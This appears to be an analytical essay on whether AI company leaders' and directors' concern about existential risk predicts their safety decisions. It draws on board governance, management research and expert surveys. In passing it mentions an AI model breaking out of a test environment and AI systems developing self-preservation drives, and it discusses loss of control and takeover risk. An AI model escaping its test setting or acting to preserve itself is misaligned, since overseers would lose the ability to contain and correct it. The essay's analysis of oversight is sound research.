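# Does Concern About Existential Risk Among AI Company Leaders and Directors Predict Their Safety Decisions?

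## The claim and how it can be tested

The people who run and oversee the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and it is unclear whether that disagreement changes what their companies do. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within four days, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Several of the directors at the time of the dismissal were worried about AI safety. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, appointed to its board Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control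 in the very near term".

Neither event is strong evidence about whether concern predicts decisions. According to OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Directors who worry about existential risk may therefore act for other reasons. They may also serve on a board for years without changing anything.

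The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which defines it as a risk that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of what that life could have become. Extinction is only one of his four classes. In the others, humanity stalls forever, reaches technological maturity in a badly flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins it. Permanent loss of control to AI can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Bostrom's "humanity" includes any successors worth caring about, but in arguments about AI companies the word nearly always refers to human beings.

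Existential-risk concern is a person's belief that existential risk from AI is likely enough to weigh in decisions, as shown by their words or by acts that involve personal sacrifice. Two directors who give the same probability of existential risk can still differ in concern, because the definition also depends on how much they think that probability should count.

### What a board can do, and who picks it

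Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. Decisions normally require a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, the board's work includes setting long-term plans and hiring and firing executives. Choosing the chief executive is the strongest of these powers, but a blunt one. Short of that, directors can approve a plan, refuse it, or demand more information first. They have a duty to read critically what management gives them, but the statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a board can lawfully get most of its information from the executives it supervises.

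Courts seldom second-guess directors who decide with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board can claim that protection whether it delays a profitable model or rushes its release. Directors owe loyalty to stockholders, but in a public benefit corporation they must also weigh a stated public purpose. Both OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations.

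On a board of nine with everyone present, one director concerned about existential risk has one of the five votes needed. Alone, that director can ask questions, argue and resign. A director's vote may count for more on a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined, can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to an agreement with California's attorney general that a reader quoted below Christiano's statement. Another reader objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and running it inside the company, which the power to halt releases doesn't cover.

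Whether people concerned about existential risk join the board and stay on it depends on who chooses the directors. The legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes the traditional pattern as a triangle with shareholders at its base. Shareholders elect the board, and the board appoints the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove directors as well. A founder who owns super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, may be able to elect and remove directors alone, and the board then supervises someone who can replace it.

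Many nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, whose sitting members choose the new ones. OpenAI's board elected three directors this way in March 2024. Such a board can preserve a founding group's concern about existential risk, or lack of concern, for decades.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a trust to elect some of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, a majority. They can also remove the directors they elect. Stockholders elect the rest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The existing trustees choose new trustees in consultation with the company, so the trust is self-perpetuating.

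### Three claims that are easy to run together

The modest claim is that concern predicts safety decisions, whatever the reason. It holds if knowing how concerned a company's leaders are helps an outsider forecast whether the company will delay a risky model. Greater concern could also predict less caution. Some people may found AI companies because they fear AI, hoping to develop it before someone careless does, and this could lead to faster development.

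The claim that concern causes safety decisions is stronger than the claim that it predicts them. It means that the company would have decided differently if someone equally able but unworried had held the same job in the same month, with the same rivals and lawyers. Nobody can observe that, so the nearest substitute is a change of leaders or directors while little else changes. In this industry, much else is usually changing too.

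A further claim is that directors' concern affects safety decisions beyond the effect of the chief executive's concern. When a worried chief executive proposes a delay and a worried board approves it, the board's beliefs may have made no difference. The claim is easier to test when directors and the chief executive disagree, or when two companies have similar chief executives but different boards, though both situations are rare. If a concerned founder picks concerned directors, the effect of the directors' opinions also cannot be separated from the founder's influence.

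### Measuring concern

Signatures on public statements are the easiest measure of concern to collect. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, so it is little help in comparing the three companies. Signatures also miss some people who have expressed concern. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, lists two co-founders of xAI as signers but not its chief executive, Elon Musk, who had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. People's beliefs, or at least their tone, can also change after they sign. According to the institute, Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the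 world, and wrote in 2025 that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

Probability estimates are less exact than they look, and most directors have never given one. In 2024 Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, without defining "bad". Christiano gave 4% over one year and 15% over three, and warned that these numbers were subjective beliefs and did not come from a model with stable outputs. The time horizon matters a lot even within one person's answers, because Christiano's two figures imply that the yearly risk rises from 4% in the first year to about 6% in the second and third.

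Private messages released in court, like the founders' emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, are useful because their writers were not addressing the public. But they are available only for companies that have been sued, litigants choose which ones to file, and the messages may be years old when they become public.

It is hard to tell from a leader's silence whether they are concerned about existential risk. The Chinese government told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so its chief executive's silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. When readers asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had never discussed this publicly. One commenter argued that his statement on joining the board was already softer than it would have been if he were an outsider.

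That leaves costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or acts that the sender could not back down from without losing money, reputation or political standing. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was an OpenAI director at the time. A company can send a costly signal by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, spending money on testing facilities, or taking on future obligations such as continuing outside verification. It can also invest in something that could earn the money back, like a model whose workings are easier to inspect. An executive who gives up shares in order to resign over safety also sends a costly signal, which an unworried executive would have little reason to imitate.

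If a company's delay of a model is used as evidence that its leaders are concerned, the same delay cannot also count as a decision that their concern predicted. The sacrifices used to measure concern have to come before the decisions under study, and preferably be made by the individual leader or director rather than the company.

### Which decisions to compare

A safety decision is a company's choice to test, delay, restrict, halt, disclose or fund something in order to reduce harm from its AI, or its choice not to. In practice the list includes:

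- testing a model for dangerous abilities before training continues or before release, and letting outsiders do so
- delaying or halting a training run or a launch
- restricting who may use a model, or for what
- publishing safety reports, incidents and the rules the company has set itself
- giving money, staff and computing power to safety research
- lobbying for or against binding rules

A company can publish safety rules and give up nothing until those rules would delay or block a launch. A safety decision that sacrifices revenue, speed or competitive position is better evidence of concern, because a company that merely wanted to look careful would avoid it. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview and, because of the model's hacking abilities, gave access only to chosen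 partners. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and, judging by his public statements, is among the most concerned people in the field. Yet xAI launched Grok 4 without the safety report that had become standard in the industry, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

Two examples can't establish a pattern, and the cases that reach the news are a skewed sample because companies announce the models they hold back but rarely disclose that they decided against another month of testing.

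### An invented example

In a hypothetical fair sample of 40 decisions, 20 come from companies with concerned leaders and 20 from companies without. The first group shows restraint in 13 decisions (65%) and the second in 7 (35%), which looks like a strong result. A researcher could then sort the same decisions by whether an incident, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, had just happened.

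| | After an incident | No recent incident | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned companies | 12 of 16 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Other companies | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Within each column, the two kinds of company showed restraint at the same rate. The overall gap arises because the concerned companies made 16 of their 20 decisions after an incident, while the others made only 4 of their 20 after one. If each group had made ten decisions after incidents and ten without, both would have shown restraint half the time. Concern therefore helps predict restraint only when the observer doesn't know which decisions followed incidents. The incidents are a confounder, a third factor whose effect an observer could mistake for the effect of concern.

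Whether a comparison of companies should adjust for their past incidents depends on how those incidents came about. If the companies with concerned leaders were unlucky, adjusting is right. If they recorded more incidents because their leaders paid people to look for them, concern affected safety decisions through those incidents, and adjusting for them hides a real effect. The incidents may also have frightened leaders who had been calm before, in which case the incidents caused the concern. Distinguishing these possibilities requires dates, especially evidence of what leaders believed before the incidents.

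The real data are also much sparser than the data in the table. There are perhaps half a dozen companies to study, and twenty decisions by one chief executive are not independent of each other. In the cell with four decisions, the rate would rise from 25% to 50% if one more of the four had been an act of restraint.

### Would any board stop?

One objection is that directors' concern about existential risk could matter only while the evidence of danger was ambiguous. If engineers told a board that the next training run would probably kill every human being, the directors would stop it to save themselves and their children, whatever they had or hadn't signed in 2023. If this objection is right, it makes most of this discussion irrelevant.

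The trouble is that self-preservation does not always recommend stopping. The economist Charles Jones works out how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the cut-off is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI),

where U is expected welfare and δ* the highest acceptable probability that everyone dies. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 2, δ* is 4.9%. Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, and the cut-off jumps to 29%. With a coefficient of 3 it goes from 1.9% to 26.5%. More money is worth little to people who already have plenty, and Jones notes that the rich should be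 less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for it. This counts in favour of the objection, since the directors of AI companies are mostly well off. But longer life is a different prize, and wealth does not dull the appetite for it in the same way.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point much further. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years by cutting death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then lengthens the average life if x, the chance that everybody dies immediately, is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then greater than 40. By the same arithmetic, a director with 20 years left would break even at nearly 99%. If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the threshold would still be 33%.

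These thresholds come from a deliberately simple model with two options, now or never. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, a high starting risk often makes waiting worthwhile, typically for a few years at most. A purely selfish board might therefore well pause, but it would have reason to restart sooner than people who care about later generations would like. The calculation counts only people now alive, whereas Bostrom's 2012 paper also counts future lives and makes reducing existential risk a dominant aim. *Full speed ahead*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, calls the newer paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He may be right about the ethics, but the objection under test concerns what frightened and self-interested directors would do, and Bostrom's results count against it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum,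 likewise concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

At least one owner has said something close to this. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of Grok 4, Musk predicted that AI would most likely turn out well, and added that even if it did not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

Competition weakens the objection further, because stopping saves a director's life only if it removes the danger. A director who expects a rival to train the same kind of model three months later faces much the same risk whether or not his own company stops, and may prefer that people he trusts train it.

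The objection now applies only when death is nearly certain, the directors all believe it, and their own company's restraint would prevent it. No AI company's board is known to have faced that choice. Christiano's estimate of 15% over three years is about three times the risk that Jones's moderately risk-averse person would accept for faster growth alone, and about half the risk that the same person would accept for a doubled lifespan. The comparison is rough because Christiano was estimating loss of control across the whole industry, not the result of one company's decision. At risks of about this size, sensible people with the same evidence can vote differently depending on what they already believe.

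If the objection is right that clear danger makes every board act alike, concerned and unconcerned companies should behave much the same after a serious incident and differ in quiet periods. The table above would then show a gap between them in the middle column and none in the left column.

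## What studies of directors and executives in other industries found

Only about half a dozen companies build the most advanced AI, but management and finance researchers have data on thousands of other firms and have debated for forty years how much it matters who runs them. Much of this work goes back to *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984), which proposed that the backgrounds of top managers partly predict a company's strategy and performance. The supposed mechanism, according to Newcastle University's *Upper Echelons Theory*, is that managers' knowledge and values affect how they interpret a situation, and therefore what they decide. If this is right, a director who thinks AI might wipe out humanity and one who finds the idea silly could read the same worrying test result and vote differently.

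Other scholars thought that leaders hardly mattered, because habit and outside pressure push similar companies into similar choices. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) describes a 1987 compromise in which leaders matter in proportion to their freedom to act, called managerial discretion. The founder of a software start-up has much more of it than the head of a regulated water company. Quigley et al. (2021) note that the measured effect of chief executives also depends on the country. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos use a theoretical model to find that complex environments enlarge small differences in expertise, because of how managers divide their limited attention.

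### Following managers from one company to another

When a cautious executive runs a cautious company, either could be the source of the caution. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate the two by following executives who changed employers. They used data on large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and found slightly over 500 managers who had spent at least three years at each of two firms. For each company policy they estimated

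y_it = α_t + γ_i + βX_it + λ_CEO + λ_CFO + λ_Others + ε_it.

Here y_it is the policy of company i in year t, for example the share of earnings it pays out as dividends. α_t stands for whatever affected all companies that year, γ_i for the company's lasting habits, and βX_it for its current circumstances, such as cash flow. The three λ terms are the personal effects of the chief executive, the finance chief and other top managers, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. λ can be separated from γ only for a manager who has worked at more than one firm. It is then the part of the policy that shows up at both firms while that person is there.

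Adding managers to the model raised the share of variation it explained by a little over four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, from 78% to 83% for research spending, and only from 39% to 41% for debt. The differences between individual managers were large. A manager at the 75th percentile for acquisitions made nearly one more a year than a manager at the 25th percentile, while the average company made fewer than one a year.

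Bertrand and Schoar also checked the timing. When a manager's first company had made one more acquisition than expected, the manager's second company tended to make about half an extra one. The relationship vanished when they moved each manager's start date at the second company three years earlier, so the policies changed after the manager arrived. That doesn't prove that the manager caused the change, because a board that has already decided to expand may hire an expansionist and wait for that person to start. Bertrand and Schoar write that they are not estimating a causal effect and that companies do not allocate executives at random.

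Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that when a chief executive left for reasons unconnected with the company's situation, such as death, the company's policies changed no more than usual. After other departures, policies changed an unusual amount, and more so where the board probably had many candidates to choose from. This suggests that boards pick a successor for the changes they expect that person to make. Directors of AI companies who are concerned about existential risk might therefore have their largest effect when they choose a chief executive, and little effect on policy between appointments.

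Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) reported a more damaging result in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. They repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and mostly found weaker effects. When they then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, the imaginary careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. Carow (2024) partly defends the method in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*. His simulations show that when few managers move between companies, shuffling them can leave the explanatory power unchanged even if managers do affect policy. He suggests comparing how much shuffling changes the explanatory power in the real data with how much it does so for a simulated policy.

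In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) later used managers who moved between companies to argue that individuals affect how exposed a company is to market-wide risk. Given the failed replication, relying on the size of any of these effects would be unwise.

### How much is luck

In a similar dispute about profits, Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the measured effect of chief executives could be chance. A chief executive serves for a few years, and a company's average return over a few noisy years will differ from its long-run average even if the chief executive does nothing. When Fitza replaced the companies' real returns with random numbers and reran the usual analysis, chief executives still "explained" 13.3% of the variation, compared with 17.7% in the real data. After he subtracted the top of the range that chance produced, the effect he could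 distinguish from chance was 3.9%.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, reproduced this result but disputed its meaning. Their sample has 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies, so a model with a term for each executive has 2,228 more adjustable terms than a model with one for each company. Dividing 2,228 by the 20,348 yearly observations gives 10.9%, almost exactly the effect they measured in pure noise. A standard correction for the number of adjustable terms removes that effect.

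| Share of variation in returns credited to chief executives | Real returns | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's replication | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The replication, corrected for the number of terms | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect does not hold up even with better statistics. This argument has some merit, because Fitza's original test simulated luck independently each year, but a lucky patent or a price boom can last for most of a CEO's tenure. A correction designed for short-lived noise would credit that luck to the CEO.

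Boards don't choose when chief executives die, so studying deaths avoids part of the problem. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examines 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. In the four days around a sudden death, the share price fell by about 1% on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Investors lost about 6% when a young founder died and gained about 7% when an old one did. The reactions also predicted the companies' later profits and survival, so they probably weren't just panic or relief.

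The average is close to zero because the effects of good and bad chief executives cancel out. Similarly, if concern about existential risk makes one founder hold back a model and another speed up development, a study of concerned leaders could find an average effect of zero even though the concern had greatly changed both founders' decisions.

### Recalls, bank losses and social responsibility

Recalls of medical products are closer to safety decisions than acquisitions or profits are, because a company must decide how quickly to admit that something it sells could kill people. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,271 recalls by 92 listed companies from 2002 to 2013. It compared each company with itself as the share of women on its board changed, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies.

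The share of women on each board ranged from zero to 45%, with an average of 14%. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, when the share was one standard deviation higher, companies recalled the most dangerous products 16 days sooner after learning of the defect. They also issued 30% more recalls for minor defects, or about three more per company over the whole period. Companies can avoid minor recalls more easily, so Wowak and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that boards with more women follow the rules more closely.

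*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020), an article for general readers, reports that boards with at least two women recalled life-threatening products almost a month sooner than all-male boards, while boards with one woman were no faster. A lone dissenter may find it hard to press for something costly, and so may a lone director who worries about existential risk. The number two shouldn't be taken literally, though, since two women on a board may not share the same opinions.

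The study also doesn't establish whether the women changed the decisions. Wowak and colleagues checked for reverse causation in several ways, but a company that is becoming more careful might appoint women and speed up recalls in the same few years. Harvard Kennedy School's list of the controls includes the company's recall history and board independence but not a change of chief executive, so a new, more careful chief executive could account for some of the effect.

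Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American bank holding companies on six measures of risk oversight. Four concern the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole bank: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether they are among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee has an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. The outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the typical bank, this was 4.7%.

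Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 11% less tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would cut the loss on an average bad day from 4.7% to 4.1%, which is useful but would not save a bank that was about to fail.

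Ellul and Yerramilli tested the effects of the risk officer's standing and the risk committee's quality separately. In the crisis years, the committee seemed to matter more for tail risk and bad loans. Over the longer period, when they compared each bank only with itself, neither had a significant effect alone. Banks with more finance experts among their directors had weaker internal risk controls, perhaps because they treated the two as substitutes. If AI companies behaved the same way, appointing a safety expert to the board could come with a weaker safety team below it.

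The bank data also bear on the idea that clear danger makes every board act alike. Russia's 1998 financial crisis hurt some banks much more than others. Risk controls became stronger across the industry afterwards, perhaps partly because of a new banking law, but the banks with the worst losses did not strengthen theirs more than the rest. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that a bank's appetite for risk is fairly rigid. That appetite might also explain both the weak controls and the losses, in which case the risk officers made less difference than they appear to have made. The researchers used several methods to rule this out as the whole explanation, but they think risk appetite and risk controls both matter and that their effects are hard to separate in the data.

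Of these studies, the research on corporate social responsibility comes closest to measuring leaders' values. Wernicke and colleagues cite Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013) for the idea that some chief executives are inclined towards such activity and others are averse to it. They estimate that chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in companies' social-responsibility ratings. This figure is high partly because their method compares each leader with the previous one. If three successive leaders score 5, 10 and 12, the second is only 1 point above the company's average of 9, but the new method counts a rise of 5. The same method attributes 38.5% of the variation in profits to chief executives, far more than older methods do with the same data.

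Chief executives had more influence on responsible acts than on irresponsible ones. Leaders' values might therefore show more in an AI company's voluntary acts, such as funding safety research, than in whether it refrains from a dangerous launch. The 30% covers all the differences between chief executives, and values are only one of them.

### What a chief executive tells a tough board

Adams and Ferreira (2005, published in the Journal of Finance in 2007) showed how a more critical board could be harmful, though so far such a board has looked useless at worst. A board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it needs information from him to do either. If he shares it, he gets better advice, but the directors can also use it to overrule him, and more independent directors are more likely to do so. A chief executive who expects this tells an independent board less, and the board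 then advises and monitors badly. Shareholders can therefore be better off with a friendlier board.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a launch is worth 10 to the chief executive as planned and 13 with the board's advice. If he tells the directors about a danger, they block the launch with probability q, and if he keeps quiet they let it through. He will tell them only if

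(1 − q) × 13 > 10,

which means that q has to be below about 23%. A friendly board that blocks one launch in ten gives him an expected 11.7, so he talks. With one critic added, q might rise to 20%. He still talks, because he expects 10.4, and the board is now twice as likely to stop the launch. A second critic raises q to 40%. Telling the board is now worth only 7.8, so he keeps quiet, and the chance that the directors stop the launch falls to zero. OpenAI's directors may have been on the wrong side of such a threshold before they dismissed Altman.

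Renée Adams said in *Is a friendly board a better board?* (2006) that she and Daniel Ferreira had "found" that friendly boards may be optimal, but this conclusion follows from the assumptions of their theory and isn't based on data from real boards. In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (2009), Adams and Ferreira also derive that a chief executive's shareholding and his private benefits from the job have opposite effects on his willingness to share information with the board. Presumably a chief executive with a large shareholding wants the board's good advice, while one who mostly enjoys being in charge has more to lose from its interference.

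The result also depends on what an uninformed board does. If the directors block half of all launches when nobody has shown them the safety tests, the chief executive gets only 5 from staying silent. He gets 7.8 from telling the board with two critics, so he prefers to tell even that board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could use its power over releases this way by refusing to approve any release it hasn't seen evidence about. Directors can also get information without going through the chief executive, from outside testers or from a senior risk officer who reports to them. Without such arrangements, directors can easily remain uninformed, because Delaware law protects those who rely on their officers' reports.

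### How far this applies to AI companies

Most research on managerial discretion suggests that leaders should matter more at AI companies than at ordinary ones. Several AI companies are young, founders still run some of them, and the technology is complicated enough for informed people to disagree about what a test result means. In Jenter and colleagues' data, share prices fell by 6.7% on average after leaders died suddenly at the smallest third of firms and rose slightly at the largest third. They fell by 4% at firms listed within the previous six years and barely moved at established ones. The leading AI companies are no longer small, however, and competition for customers and computing power limits what any of their leaders can do alone.

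The findings about how boards work probably apply best to AI companies, because they don't depend much on what the directors care about and don't require the directors to be right about the risk. Boards influence policy by choosing chief executives, a single dissenter may achieve little, and directors who depend on management for information may not hear about decisions they would have opposed.

Hardly any of these studies measure beliefs. Researchers count women, degrees and years in finance because those are easy to look up and change slowly. A director's opinion of existential risk is harder to find out and can change within a month. A trait associated with prompt recalls of faulty heart stents also may not be associated with fear of AI systems that don't exist yet.

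The harms in these studies also differ from the existential risk attributed to AI. Companies in the recall study had dealt with defective products for years, under a regulator that defined how serious each one was. A bank's bad days show up in its share price. Ellul and Yerramilli mention one explanation of the 2008 crisis that sounds closer to AI, which is that bankers judged risk by past experience and neglected disasters that seemed improbable. But the banks' shareholders lost money in that crisis and economists could then check which controls had helped, which would be impossible after human extinction. Researchers can study delays, tests and restrictions at AI companies, but not whether those decisions prevented a catastrophe.

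Even for those decisions, there is too little data to use the methods from other industries. Following six companies for ten years, each with two successive chief executives, would give 60 observations and add six terms to the model. If the decisions were pure noise, the chief executives would still appear to explain 10% of the variation on average, about the same as in Quigley and Graffin's data. With so few observations, the figure could easily be 3% or 20% by chance. A researcher who found that leaders explained 20% of the variation in AI companies' safety decisions would therefore learn almost nothing, and would do better to read the emails and board minutes from each case.

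## How experts, the public and AI company leaders rate the risk

Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely AI is to kill or permanently disempower humanity, but hardly any of those people run AI companies. Of the 272 experts who ranked AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only nine said they worked at a company building the most advanced models. The surveys can still serve as a baseline, because if companies picked directors from among AI experts without considering their views on existential risk, those directors would hold roughly the same opinions as the experts surveyed.

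### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had all published at a leading venue in the previous year. AI Impacts asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%.

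In 2022, 48% had given it at least a 10% chance. Concern therefore fell over the period when ChatGPT came out, even though researchers came to expect machines to outperform people at everything 13 years sooner than they had before. People who expect powerful AI soon don't necessarily expect it to be fatal.

These researchers were not good at predicting progress in their own field. In 2023 they thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026, systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The researchers' estimates of extinction risk could be just as wrong, in either direction.

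According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought specialists in particular risks together with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* notes that the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. That makes their low estimate of the risk from AI less reassuring.

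The same institute now runs a standing panel, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026, before the incidents of that summer, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The figures for 2030 are 0.08% and 1%. The tournament's AI specialists had put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming any particular speed of progress. The newer panel therefore seems less worried, probably because the institute recruited it differently.

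### How wording and samples move the answers

| Event | Who answered | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control future AI | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Superforecasters and AI specialists, 2022 | 0.38% and 3% |
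| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters and AI specialists, 2022 | 2.1% and 12% |
| The same, given slow or rapid AI progress | Expert panel, 2026 | 2% or 10% |

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Each researcher saw only one of these questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the question that mentioned loss of control had twice the median of the other, as it did in 2022. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

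The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among an audience at Harvard, who answered a question close to the one in the first row. The audience had come to hear about existential risk, so they were presumably more worried than most people. Their question also added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

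Even careful organisations can misread their own questions. For one early result, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists to predict a future judgment about AI progress, but reported their answers as ordinary probabilities of that progress. It corrected its account in *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out the mistake.

Medians also don't show how much people disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers in the first row and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 AI models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Many of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts, so the models were probably repeating what people had written. A director who asks a chatbot for the expert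 view will therefore get an answer that understates how much experts disagree.

Some critics think surveys of this kind ask about the wrong thing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, lost privacy and workers' rights. The researchers surveyed were also concerned about harms other than extinction, and about 86% of them thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed.

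### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 answers. Opinions fell into two clusters, with some people seeing AI as a controllable tool that its owners could always switch off and others expecting advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

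Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A director who says that catastrophic risk deserves attention therefore reveals very little, because many people who think the danger is exaggerated agree.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about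 the subject.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to test whether reading it changed their opinions. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. A single passage is a weak intervention, and a board that hears from its safety team every month might react differently. Still, the result suggests that a company that wants concerned directors would do better to appoint them than to give its current directors a short text to read.

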